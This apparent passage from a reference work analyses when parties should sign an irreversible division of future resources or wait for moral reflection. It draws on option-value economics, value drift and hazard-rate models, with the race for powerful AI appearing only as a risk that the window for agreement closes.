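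Much of the world has moved towards liberal values over the past few centuries, but Forethought points out that people can converge for reasons other than moral insight. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Even where progress was real, it often happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, which chickens cannot do and AI systems designed never to complain would not do.

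The case for optimism is that AI could vastly increase moral reflection. Many moral disputes may rest on factual disagreements or errors of reasoning that a capable adviser could point out. Forethought expects that people will be able to run billions of reflections, each simulating what they would think after millions of years, and that AI will very likely become better at ethical reasoning than any human. But Forethought doubts that this would lead people to agree. They could start from different assumptions, choose advisers with different training, or allow only reflection that leaves a favourite doctrine unchanged, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

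AI is therefore more likely to shorten the wait than to guarantee a shared answer. A shorter wait is valuable even if the evidence is weak. At a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, it is worth waiting a year for evidence that makes the parties only 60 percent confident in a view. But if reflection leaves each party certain of a different view, they may still have to settle for an even split, after risking their chance to divide the resources and gaining nothing from the wait.

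### Learning and value drift

Good's theorem assumes that the person who chooses later wants the same things as the person who decides to wait. Over decades that may be false, because the people in charge may come to want something else or be replaced. *Value drift* is a change in what decision-makers want that isn't caused by better reasons or evidence. It can make waiting harmful even if everyone becomes better informed.

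We can model this as a series of generations, each of which can either make an irreversible decision or leave it to the next. Later generations know more, but their preferences have moved away from those of earlier ones. In this model, generations often decide too early. A generation might be happy to leave the choice to its children, who know more and want nearly the same things. But if it expects the children to pass the choice on as well, the decision may fall to distant descendants with very different preferences. So the generation decides at once, and everyone loses the benefit of further learning. Subsidies for patient generations could in principle solve this, but later generations would have to repay the cost.

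The result depends on the assumption that losses grow with the square of the distance between the decision and what a generation wants or what best fits the facts, so people tolerate a small gap but not a large one. If losses grow in proportion to the distance instead, the generations either decide immediately or keep delegating until the end. The model also treats every generation's preferences as equally valid, so one generation can have better information than another but not better values.

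Parties to a division cannot make that assumption, because they are waiting in the hope that their successors will have better values. A simple test for telling learning from drift is whether people today would accept the change in values if they understood the reasons for it. Their grandchildren might give more weight to animals because of a sound argument that nobody has thought of yet, which would be learning, or less weight because a meat company ran a successful advertising campaign, which would be drift. The change in opinion alone does not show which has happened.

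### If moral theories cannot be compared

The foundation's calculation assumes that a year of healthy human life has the same value whether or not hens matter. MacAskill and colleagues show how much can depend on such assumptions. If ordinary morality gives human welfare 10,000 times the weight of animal welfare, a view on which the two count equally could either raise the value of animal welfare 10,000-fold or lower the value of human welfare to that of animals. Discovering that the first version is true would greatly raise the stakes of a decision about animals, but discovering that the second is true would not. If there is no fact about how the two theories' scales line up, moral information may seem to have no definite value.

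Lloyd denies that such comparisons between theories are possible, but still finds that moral information has value. His approach gives each theory an imaginary agent, who is certain that the theory is true and controls a share of resources equal to the credence in it. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and an infallible oracle will reveal for a fee which one is true. Without the oracle, the agents settle on a compromise that each rates at 900. Each is certain that the oracle would endorse its theory and that it would then control all the resources, an outcome it rates at 1,000. Both would therefore pay up to 100, the same amount that a calculation using a common scale would justify.

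The same reasoning works for imperfect evidence in the running example. If the evidence is right 80 percent of the time, each agent expects to end up with 80 percent of resources in those cases and 20 percent otherwise. On its own scale, this is worth 80.5, so h* is about 32 percent instead of 36. Both agents would accept the same risk without comparing their scales. This agreement is somewhat artificial, since each agent is certain of a theory that the actual person doubts, but it shows that the case for waiting doesn't require a common scale.

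Lloyd also argues that past bargains between theories should stop being binding when credences change. Someone who has largely rejected a theory should not remain bound by the "dead hand" of her earlier credences. An irreversible division would bind people in this way, even if everyone later rejected a view it favours.

### If there is nothing to discover

If anti-realism is true, there may be no moral facts for the parties to discover through reflection. They might still learn about physics or the minds of animals, but a purely moral question would have no answer to wait for.

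*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay in a series on anti-realism, replies much as MacAskill does in *Better Futures* that people can be wrong about their *idealized values*, or what they would value if perfectly wise and informed. The essay imagines a reflection retreat with a superintelligent adviser, where visitors can interview simulated philosophers or learn what they would believe had they read the same books in a different order. Before giving away most of a galaxy, even someone who rejects moral facts may want to know where such reflection would lead.

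But such a process may have no single result. A person's values are *under-defined* if nothing about that person determines which values are theirs. This could happen if small changes in the conditions of reflection led to very different convictions. The essay warns that the order of arguments or an AI adviser's phrasing could have such effects, and the trolley questions show that order can affect even professional philosophers. The essay concludes that at some point people have to commit to some values instead of waiting to discover them. Further reflection is still clearly worthwhile for anyone who does not yet understand the options, but someone who understands them and already has firm convictions has less reason to wait.

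Different parties may also have different idealized values. Forethought argues that even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is and which experiences are best, and that anti-realism gives no reason to expect them to agree.

Doubts about realism reduce the value of waiting without eliminating it. Suppose there is a 62 percent chance that the question has an answer and reflection will find it, and that otherwise the parties divide the resources evenly. Then W is 88.9 and h* is about 47 percent, compared with 59 percent if success is certain. The 62 percent figure, used only for illustration, is the share of philosophers who favoured realism in 2020, not a probability. Even committed realists should probably use a lower number, since an answer can exist without anyone finding it.

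### If nobody acts on what they learn

Jonny's forecast is worthless if he is too lazy to reserve the stall. MacAskill and colleagues' method for valuing moral information likewise assumes that the agent does what she judges she ought to do. But the people who reflect on a division now may not be the ones who make it later. If the later decision-makers ignore moral arguments, they will not use the option that waiting gives them.

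Forethought thinks this could happen even if moral realism is true, because the correct view might strike most people as alien. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs are motivating by nature. If they are, people may avoid learning things that would make them act against their own interests. If they are not, people may learn the truth and carry on as before, like someone who believes they ought to give more to charity but does not.

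One reply is that people will be more generous once they are rich enough to have satisfied their own wants. Today's billionaires show little sign of this. By Forethought's estimate, they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion. A second reply is that altruists may gain influence over time because they are more willing to save for the distant future. But that would take a long time, and patient people can also be selfish or attached to a mistaken ideology.

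The harm from ignoring the answer depends on what the later decision-makers do instead. Suppose that in the running example reflection settles the question, but there is only an even chance that anyone acts on the answer. If the parties divide evenly when the answer is ignored, W is 85.4 and h* is 41 percent. If those in charge give everything to a view chosen for reasons unrelated to its truth, W is 75 and h* is 17 percent. In this second case, W is lower than D when the chance of acting on the answer is below about 41 percent, and the parties should then divide now even if the window will never close.

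## The premium that an irreversible commitment must earn

A standard cost-benefit analysis compares a project with doing nothing and approves it if the expected benefits exceed the costs. A division of future resources passes that test easily. In this reference's running example, an even split is worth 70.7 and never agreeing on one is worth 50. But parties who can also divide later have a third choice, which may be better than both. An irreversible choice must therefore beat its alternatives by some margin before it is worth making now. This margin is called the *irreversibility premium*. Economists first learned to measure it by studying wild land.

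### Developing wild land

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. They found that an analysis is biased towards development if it ignores that development is irreversible. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. The effect applies even to a planner who cares only about expected benefits and not about risk.

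*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out a simple version of the model. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of land, and land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. At first, the planner knows only the first-period benefits of each use. Before the second choice, the planner learns the second-period benefits from research, whether or not they have already developed the land. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing.

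Let B₁(1) and B₁(0) be the first-period benefits of developing the land and of preserving it, and let B₂(1) and B₂(0) be the uncertain benefits in the second period. With E for expected value, a planner who develops at once expects

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)].

The research makes no difference to this sum, because it comes too late to change anything. A planner who preserves the land at first, and learns nothing before choosing again, expects

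B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}.

A planner who preserves the land and then learns the truth expects

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}].

The third sum is never smaller than the second, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. Their difference is the *quasi-option value*, which is the value of what one can learn before making an irreversible choice, given that one postpones it.

When present evidence favors development in the second period, the planner should still develop now only if B₁(1) exceeds B₁(0) by more than the quasi-option value. The quasi-option value is therefore the irreversibility premium in this model.

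Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this with a partly hypothetical example. A deliberate search in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico had found a perennial wild relative of corn that resists several major viruses. Breeders might use it to produce cheaper corn, but only if nobody had cleared its habitat first. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25 percent chance that preserving the land will bring any future benefit. The expected future benefit is $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development.

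Development looks about four times as good as preservation, yet the quasi-option value is $328 million. The planner should therefore leave the land alone for now unless the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop the land for any immediate advantage.

### Building a factory

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for firms, most fully in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Pindyck had explained in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that most investments resemble the factory described earlier, in that the firm can delay them but cannot get its money back.

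That example left out interest and lost sales, but one from Dixit and Pindyck includes both. A factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will either fall to $100 or rise to $300, with equal probability, and then stay there. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through the example at an interest rate of 10 percent. Building today brings an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $773 today. A firm that builds at once therefore gives up an option to postpone worth $173.

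### Two meanings of option value

Both groups of economists called their result an option value. Fisher compared the two models in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) and concluded that the values were equal. If so, environmental economists could have borrowed freely from the much larger literature on investment. But in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2003), Mensink and Requate found flaws in the proof, and Fisher later conceded that the two values are equal only in special cases.

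In the widget factory example, if the firm committed today to building next year whatever the price, it would expect a profit of $545, about $55 less than if it built now. Learning the price before deciding raises the value of waiting from $545 to $773, so the quasi-option value is $227 after rounding. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is only $173 because it also subtracts the $55 lost by delaying.

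Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes quasi-option value as the value of learning conditional on postponement, and Dixit and Pindyck's measure as the net value of postponement under learning. When parties are dividing resources, quasi-option value is how much reflection would help them once they have decided to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck's measure is how much better off they are for having waited.

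Suppose that in the running example reflection has a 20 percent chance of settling the moral question, so W is 76.6, and that the closing probability h is 10 percent, equivalent to a hazard rate of about 1 percent a year over ten years. Parties who commit get 70.7. Parties who wait and reflect can expect 0.9 × 76.6 + 0.1 × 50 = 73.9. Parties who wait without reflecting divide evenly if the window stays open, and can expect 0.9 × 70.7 + 0.1 × 50 = 68.6.

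The quasi-option value is 73.9 − 68.6, or (1 − h)(W − D) = 5.3. The net gain from waiting is 73.9 − 70.7 = 3.2. The two differ by h(D − L) = 2.1, the expected loss from closure. In the basic calculation, 5.3 was the information gain and 2.1 was the loss from delay. Mensink and Requate likewise split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which here is −2.1.

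The only advantage of committing over waiting without learning anything is that it removes the risk of closure. Removing that risk is worth 2.1, but committing must earn a premium of at least 5.3 to make up for the lost chance to learn. The advantage is 3.2 too small, so the parties should wait.

The table compares this case with a closing probability of 40 percent, or a hazard rate of about 5 percent a year.

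| | h = 10% | h = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Wait without learning | 68.6 | 62.4 |
| Wait and learn | 73.9 | 65.9 |
| Quasi-option value | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Expected cost of closure | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| Net gain from waiting | 3.2 | −4.8 |
| Dixit and Pindyck's option value | 3.2 | 0 |

At a 40 percent risk, the quasi-option value is still positive, but the parties should commit. Anyone who mistook that value, 3.5, for the gain from waiting would wrongly wait. Dixit and Pindyck's value is zero here because an option to wait is worth nothing to parties who would not use it, though reflection would still help them if they had to wait. The opposite mistake would be to subtract the cost of closure from the net gain of 3.2 at the lower risk, which already includes that cost.

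One of Traeger's examples works in the same way, although nothing in it can expire. A project costs 1 and is equally likely to pay 4 or nothing, so starting it now has an expected profit of 1. A planner who waits to learn whether it will pay starts it only if it will, which raises the expected profit to 1.5, but that profit comes later and must be discounted. Waiting is better only if a unit of value next period is worth more than two thirds of a unit today. Similarly, under the break-even rule for a division with D = 1, W = 1.5 and L = 0, the parties should wait only if the window has more than a two-thirds chance of staying open.

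The two measures are equal when delay has no drawback apart from the lost chance to learn. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) shows that the pure postponement value is negative whenever an uninformed decision-maker would act at once. In the running example, this holds at any positive risk of closure. Under linear returns, however, D and L are both 50 and W is 60, so both measures are 9 at a 10 percent risk.

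Economists disagree about which measure is more useful. The 2015 paper on the widget factory finds little practical use for the quasi-option value. Traeger agrees that Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the simplest guide to a decision, but thinks the quasi-option value shows the trade-offs better. Having both helps with a division, because people who agree that waiting has a net value of 3.2 may still disagree about how much there is to learn and to lose.

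### When waiting is also irreversible

In the land model, a planner who preserves the land can still develop it later. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) studies the opposite case, in which failing to act is irreversible.

The prospect of learning more can be a reason to act now, as in the case of a polluted lake. Nutrients from sewage feed algae, and when the algae die, the nutrients sink into the sediment and later return to the water. Even after the sewage stops, the trout may never come back, because another fish may have taken their place. If the authorities build a treatment plant and then learn that the lake was in no danger, they can let the pollution resume, but if they do nothing and then learn that it was close to collapse, it may be too late to save it.

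Fisher and Hanemann call a period *critical* if the authorities expect that, if they don't act during it, acting later will never be worthwhile, whatever they learn. Information that arrives after a missed critical period has no value because it cannot change what anyone does. This kind of irreversibility depends on values as well as physical facts. The trout could die out without the period being critical if the authorities care little about trout. A steel mill beside the lake could physically be converted into a bowling alley, but building the mill is irreversible in this sense if nobody expects the conversion ever to be worth the cost.

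If the window for a division is certain to close before reflection can produce an answer (h = 100 percent), the present is a critical period. The quasi-option value is then zero, and the parties should commit as long as a division is better than the fallback. Usually they will be less sure that the window will close so soon. Fisher and Hanemann also consider pollution damage that becomes permanent only after a further period, which gives the authorities time to learn something and act on it. The prospect of learning can then favour either acting or waiting. Fisher and Hanemann suspect that information is usually worth more to authorities who have already acted to control pollution, but they treat this as an empirical question.

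The authorities can shut down a treatment plant, whereas the parties cannot undo a binding division. Climate policy is a closer parallel because both acting and waiting have lasting consequences. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, distinguish two kinds of irreversibility, as Charles Kolstad had in 1996. *Environmental irreversibility* arises because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and *investment irreversibility* arises because nobody can recover the money spent on replacing coal plants. A society that cuts emissions and then finds that the damage is small has wasted its investment, while one that waits and finds that the damage is large must live with the gas it has emitted.

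Economists who modelled this choice reached different conclusions. Pindyck found that greater uncertainty about the social cost of pollution is a reason to delay cutting emissions. Kolstad, like Alistair and David Ulph in 1997, found that the prospect of learning favours early cuts only under certain technical assumptions about society's preferences and how uncertainty is resolved. Saphores and Carr note that the Ulphs left out investment irreversibility.

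In Saphores and Carr's model, the amount of pollutant in the environment fluctuates at random, and a planner can cut emissions once, at a cost that can't be recovered. If the fluctuations are small, the two kinds of irreversibility favor opposite choices, and no simple rule holds. If they are large enough, the planner should cut emissions immediately. Damage rises more than in proportion to the amount of pollutant, so larger fluctuations raise the expected damage from continuing to pollute.

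Greater uncertainty can therefore favour delay in one model and immediate action in another, depending on what is uncertain. In deciding when to divide future resources, more doubt about which moral view is correct can increase the value of waiting, but more doubt about whether the winner of a race for power would act on either view can make the fallback worse, which favours dividing now.

### Learning after a division

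Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 formula compares the value of future information to someone who acts now with its value to someone who waits, without assuming that waiting keeps more options open. In the land model, information is worthless to a planner who has developed the land. The running example likewise assumes that information is worthless to parties who have committed, as though the agreement fixed forever how each side must use its share.

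A division might fix only the size of the shares. If reflection then settled the moral question, the mistaken side would have some chance, c, of choosing to devote its half to the correct view. Reflection has a 20 percent chance of success and a full share is worth 29.3 more than half, so learning adds 5.9c to the value of committing. It adds 5.3 to the value of deferring, rather than the full 5.9, because the parties can use the answer only if the window is still open.

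The window has a 90 percent chance of staying open, so the prospect of learning favours committing if c is above 90 percent and deferring if c is lower. Even when c is lower, the expected loss from the window closing is still a reason to commit. With the fallback unchanged, committing is better overall once c is above about 55 percent.

This weakens the case for waiting more than it may seem to. W depends on the assumption that people who turn out to be mistaken will give up their claims once they hear the arguments. Anyone who relies on that assumption needs a reason to think the same people would refuse if they already owned half of everything. They might well refuse, since owners often defend what they have, but then they might also be less generous in a later negotiation than that assumption implies.

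### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, examines in general how the prospect of better information should change what a person does now. The person makes a first choice, receives evidence about the state of the world, and then makes a second choice. Epstein compares two such problems in which the person starts equally uncertain but expects more evidence in one than in the other.

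The simplest case is an all-or-nothing choice between an irreversible act and an alternative that leaves both acts available later. More evidence can then never shift the choice towards the irreversible act, because evidence is useful only to someone who has not yet committed. In the running example, better reflection raises the value of deferring and leaves the value of a fully binding division at 70.7. The loss from closure can still exceed the gain from better reflection.

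The answer is less clear when the first choice is a matter of degree. Let x be the size of the first step, and let J(x, p) be the best expected value that the person can still achieve after taking it and arriving at beliefs p. Epstein's condition concerns the marginal value of x, which is how much J rises when x increases slightly. Better evidence raises the best x if this marginal value is a convex function of p, and lowers the best x if the function is concave. If the function is neither, better evidence can raise or lower the best x, depending on the evidence.

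Convexity matters because better evidence spreads out the beliefs a person might end up with, and by Jensen's inequality a wider spread raises the average of a convex function.

Epstein applies this to a planner who can pave farmland to build highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. Here x is the amount of farmland left intact. An extra acre of farmland is valuable if the news is good for farming, but adds nothing if the news is good for highways, because the planner will pave it anyway. The marginal value of farmland therefore never falls below zero, however bad the news for farming, but rises as the news improves. That makes it convex, so a planner who expects to learn more should pave less now.

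Saving does not fit this pattern. Epstein finds that the prospect of learning can make people spend either less or more today, even though spending is irreversible. Better information lets people put their savings to better use, which is a reason to save more, but it also means they need less money to achieve the same result.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find a precise dividing line for a similar problem. In their model, people consume something that may turn out to be toxic, and the harm depends on how much they consume in total. Researchers will later learn more about the danger. People could put off sacrifices until they know whether they are needed, but that would leave them more exposed if the news is bad. For a utility function v, the prospect of learning justifies consuming less now only if

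−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′).

The left-hand side measures *prudence*, the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier. The fraction on the right measures aversion to risk. The square root of consumption satisfies the condition. With logarithmic utility, in which returns diminish faster, the two sides are equal and the prospect of learning makes no difference. If returns diminish faster still, people should consume more now. (The square root in the running example values a share of resources and not consumption, so this result does not carry over directly.)

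Gollier and colleagues therefore find only limited support for the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay preventing serious and irreversible harm. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, argues that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than most people recognise, and does so whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. The effect fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

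### When to keep options open

The advice to keep options open works well if one act preserves every option that the other does and delay has no other drawback. A division meets these conditions if the window is certain to stay open and the agreement would permanently fix how each share is used. Parties who might learn something useful should then wait. The advice also works under linear returns when the fallback is a fair gamble between the two views, because the parties lose nothing in expectation if the window closes.

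Sometimes keeping an option open has no value. Saphores and Carr describe a study of a proposed development in a canyon on the Snake River, where the benefits of preservation were growing relative to those of development. If development was not worthwhile at once, it never would be, so the planner gained nothing by keeping it available. A division that foreseeably grows less attractive with time would be a similar case.

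More often, both acting now and waiting can close off options. In the running example, the parties lose 29.3 by signing now if the window would have stayed open and reflection would have succeeded, which has a probability of 18 percent. They lose 20.7 by waiting if the window closes, which has a probability of 10 percent. The expected loss is 5.3 from signing now and 2.1 from waiting, so the parties should wait.

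If the winner of a race for power would ignore both moral views, the fallback is worth nothing. The loss from closure then rises from 20.7 to 70.7, and the expected loss from waiting rises to 7.1. The parties should sign at once, even though they have just as much to learn as before and the window is no more likely to close. An agreement that they could later undo would change the comparison again, because it would protect them from closure and still let them act on what they might learn.

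## How possible expiry changes the value of waiting

The firm in the widget example could build its factory at any time because nobody could take the opportunity away. People who want to divide future resources might lose their opportunity by waiting. This risk reduces the premium that an irreversible commitment must earn, and a well-known investment model shows by how much.

### How far benefits must exceed costs

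*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a government that plans to build a canal through Everglades National Park. As in the land model, the government can put off the project but cannot undo the damage. Let V be the present value of the canal's benefits if the government builds today, and F the cost, including the lost recreation in the park. The government knows both figures today, but V will change as new information arrives.

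In the model, V follows *geometric Brownian motion*, which is often used to describe share prices. In each short interval V rises or falls by a random percentage, with an average growth rate of α and a variance of σ² a year. F stays fixed, and the government discounts future gains at rate ρ.

The best policy is to wait until V reaches some level C and then build at once, for a gain of C − F. Nobody knows when that day will come, or whether it will. Seen from today, a dollar received on that day is worth (V/C)^β, where β is the solution greater than 1 of

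½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = ρ.

The option to build is therefore worth (C − F) × (V/C)^β. A higher C brings a larger gain but a longer wait. The option is worth most when C is β/(β − 1) times F, so the government should build once

V/F ≥ β/(β − 1).

Suppose that the benefits, V, have no tendency to grow, and that the discount rate and the variance are both 0.02. (McDonald and Siegel put the variance of the stock market at twice that.) Then β(β − 1) = 2, so β is 2 and it is best to wait until V is twice the cost. If V only equals the cost today, building at once gains nothing, but the option to build is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost. V has an even chance of ever doubling, which would bring a gain of a dollar, so the expected gain is 50 cents before discounting. Discounting for the delay halves that to 25 cents.

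The rule depends only on the ratio of V to F. It also works if F fluctuates, in which case σ² is the variance of that ratio. If benefits and costs tend to rise and fall together, the ratio moves less and there is less reason to wait.

### Adding a hazard rate

Now suppose that V can fall to zero without warning, at a hazard rate λ. An inventor who delays the launch of a product faces this risk if someone else may bring out a better version. Waiting pays off after t years only if V has not collapsed by then, which has a probability of e^(−λt). The discount factor for t years is e^(−ρt). Multiplying the two gives e^(−(ρ+λ)t), so the risk of collapse has exactly the same effect as adding λ to the discount rate, and β now solves

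½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = ρ + λ.

The table applies this to the canal, with the same discount rate, variance and zero growth as before.

| λ per year | β | V/F at which to invest | Value of the option when V = F, per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 25.0 cents |
| 4% | 3 | 1.50 | 14.8 cents |
| 10% | 4 | 1.33 | 10.5 cents |
| 18% | 5 | 1.25 | 8.2 cents |

The first 4 percentage points of risk remove half of the premium, and the next 6 remove only a third of what remains.

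β/(β − 1) stays above 1 however high λ is. Nishihara (2010), in *Evaluating the occurrence and disappearance of real options*, derives the same adjustment to the discount rate and states the limit. As λ grows without bound, the premium disappears and a firm should invest whenever value exceeds cost. It should never invest when value is below cost, because it loses nothing by letting a bad project lapse.

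In a division, the fallback takes the place of the cost, because by signing the parties give up whatever would have happened without an agreement. Subtracting L from both sides of the basic rule shows the margin by which a division must beat the fallback. The parties should commit when

D − L ≥ (1 − h)(W − L).

In the running example, W − L is 50 if reflection is certain to settle the question. To be worth making now, a division must beat the fallback by 50 if the window is sure to stay open, by 30 if the probability of closing is 40 percent, and by 5 if it is 90 percent. An even split beats the fallback by 20.7, so it is better than waiting when the probability of closing is above 59 percent.

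As in the basic calculation, a party should not accept a division worse than its fallback, even if the chance to divide is certain to expire. If a rival offers a fifth of all resources to a party with no moral doubts and an even chance of winning everything, that party values the offer at 44.7 and the race at 50, so it should refuse even if the offer expires tonight.

The hazard rate matters more for a division than for a canal. McDonald and Siegel note that if V is expected to grow as fast as the discount rate, an investor loses nothing by waiting and so will never invest. Parties who care equally about all future generations have a discount rate near zero, so with no growth and no hazard they would wait forever for better information. A hazard rate of 2 percent a year is enough to bring the threshold back to 2, because the risk of closure gives these parties a reason to act sooner, as impatience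 does for a firm.

### Sudden loss and gradual decline

An opportunity can also lose value gradually. If V declines by an average of 5 percent a year, with no risk of sudden collapse, McDonald and Siegel find that the option on a project worth exactly its cost falls from 25 cents to 6.3 cents per dollar, and the threshold falls from 2 to about 1.2. At a decline of 25 percent a year, the option is worth 1.4 cents and the threshold is 1.04.

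A hazard rate of 5 percent a year also destroys an average of 5 percent of V each year, but by the same formula it leaves the option worth 13.7 cents and the threshold at 1.46. Sudden loss does less harm than steady decline because a project that escapes it keeps its full value and may still reach the threshold, while a declining project has to rise against its trend. An investor who can choose not to invest would rather have an even chance of a very good project or a worthless one than a guaranteed mediocre one.

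The economist Robert Merton found that a risk of complete ruin makes an option to buy a share more valuable, because shareholders who face that risk demand faster growth in the meantime, and the option holder benefits from that growth. The parties to a division get no such compensation for the risk that their opportunity will expire, so his result does not carry over to them.

In the running example, gradual decline has the same effect as the risk of sudden loss. Suppose every possible agreement loses 5 percent of its advantage over the fallback each year, for instance because one side keeps settling territory that the parties might have shared. The break-even arrival rate of answers is then the same as for a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, because the parties are waiting for a single answer, not for a fluctuating price to rise against a downward trend.

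### Risks that also destroy what was committed

The inventor's competitor could also bring out a better product after the launch, and then launching early would not have helped. McDonald and Siegel's V, the value of the completed project, already reflects anything that may go wrong after the investment. A new danger that threatens finished projects as well as postponed ones therefore lowers both V and the threshold for investing.

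Balter, Huisman and Kort (2019), in *Finite project life and (in)finite options duration*, separate the two effects for a monopolist that must decide when to enter a market where the price fluctuates. With the canal's discount rate, variance and growth, their formulas show that a hazard rate of 4 percent a year lowers the price at which the monopolist should enter by a third if only firms that have not yet invested are at risk. The same hazard rate triples the entry price if only finished plants are at risk, because a plant with a short life has to earn back its cost quickly. If the risk applies both before and after entry, the entry price doubles. They conclude that in general a risk that applies at both stages could raise or lower the entry price.

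The same distinction applies to a division. Let k be the chance that an event which would close the window would also destroy a division already in force, leaving the parties with the fallback. Committing is then worth D − hk(D − L), and the break-even closing probability becomes

h* = (W − D)/[(W − L) − k(D − L)].

In the running example, h* is 59 percent if k is zero, as before, 74 percent if k is one half, and 100 percent if k is one. If signing offers no protection against a takeover, the risk of one is no reason to hurry, however high that risk is. If reflection has only a 20 percent chance of success, raising k from zero to one half raises h* from 22 to 36 percent.

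A disaster that killed everyone would end both a signed division and an open negotiation. If the choice between committing and deferring does not affect the risk of such a disaster, the risk multiplies D, W and L by the same factor and leaves h* unchanged. The hazard rate λ should therefore include only dangers that would prevent an unsigned division but leave a signed one in force. Using the total risk from AI instead would lead people to sign too early.

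### When nobody knows the closing date

A patent holder knows when the patent will expire. McDonald and Siegel leave out the case of a known expiry date because it has no exact solution, but they note that on the final day the threshold for investing equals the cost, since waiting is no longer possible.

A known closing date would greatly help the parties to a division, because they could wait until then without risk. Suppose the window will close in exactly ten years and reflection has a 20 percent chance of settling the question by then. The parties' best plan, worth 76.6, is to reflect until the last day and divide evenly if they still have no answer.

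Now suppose they know only that the window will last ten years on average, with a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year. Answers arrive at a rate of about 2.2 percent a year, so λ/μ is about 4.5, far above the threshold of 1.41. The parties should clearly sign at once and accept 70.7. Waiting was clearly better when they knew the closing date, so uncertainty about the date reverses the decision even though the average is unchanged.

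Uncertainty about when the window closes favoured waiting in the basic calculation, which kept the average hazard rate fixed. It has the opposite effect here because this comparison keeps the average closing date fixed. Its effect on the decision therefore depends on which average is held fixed.

Textbook models predict that greater uncertainty leads firms to delay investment and makes the option to invest more valuable. In *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda show that neither prediction is reliable when the uncertainty is about the date of a harmful event. They use distributions more flexible than a constant hazard rate because a constant rate has only one parameter, so changing the spread of possible dates would also change the average.

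In one example, a monopolist can launch a product at a cost of 7,000. Profits grow by 5 percent a year until an unknown date, then shrink by 5 percent a year as customers move to a substitute. The average date is two years away in every case compared. As the variance of the date rises from 5 to 8 to 40, the best launch time gets earlier, from 0.58 years to 0.56 and then 0.2. The value of the opportunity rises from 560 to 627, then falls to 598.

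The firm launches earlier because a wider spread around the same average makes a very early or very late decline more likely, and a decline around the time the firm is about to launch less likely. The firm therefore gains less by waiting to see whether the decline begins. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda prove that a wider spread hastens the launch if and only if it lowers the hazard rate at the planned launch date. The value can fall because the firm launches when its expected profit is highest, even though a decline could begin soon afterwards and cause a loss.

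### What survival teaches

If the hazard rate is constant and known, the parties learn nothing about the next year from a year without closure. If they do not know the rate, each year without closure is evidence that it is low.

Such evidence favours launching in the monopolist's case, because the event would damage a product already on sale, but it favours waiting when the choice is whether to sign a binding division. Suppose the hazard rate is equally likely to be 1 or 20 percent a year, and answers arrive at a rate of 2.2 percent a year. Waiting until either an answer or closure comes is worth 84.5 at the low hazard rate and 55.0 at the high one, an average of 69.8. Signing now is worth 70.7, so the parties should sign.

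But if they hesitate for a year and the window happens to stay open, the chance that the hazard rate is the low one rises to about 55 percent. Waiting is then worth 71.2, so they should hold out for an answer. If the estimated hazard rate falls with time, the best plan is either to sign immediately or to wait until the question is settled. Waiting for a few years and then signing anyway would expose them to the period when the window is most likely to close, with the least chance to learn the answer.

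The race for powerful AI could instead make the hazard rate climb each year, in which case a long quiet period would be no reason to expect another. Waiting a few years can then be the best choice. If answers arrive at a rate of 2.2 percent a year, the parties should reflect while the hazard rate is below about 3.2 percent and sign when it passes that level.

### Rivals who move first

The analysis so far assumes that the parties do not affect when the window closes. But if it closes because one of them seizes control, the hazard rate depends on what they do. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes two common shortcuts for dealing with competitors in investment models. The model adds a steady cost of waiting if a firm can foresee their arrival, or a risk of sudden loss if it cannot. Both shortcuts favour earlier investment, but neither explains why competitors arrive when they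 do.

*Pre-emption* means moving early to stop a rival from moving first. Suppose two firms can each adopt a new technology. The first to adopt will earn more for a while, but both would prefer to wait until the technology is cheaper. If one firm plans to adopt in June, the other gains by adopting in May. The first firm, foreseeing this, plans for April instead. The date gets earlier until going first is no more profitable than going second. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, prove that the threat of pre-emption equalises the two firms' gains in this way. The result does not always hold for more than two firms.

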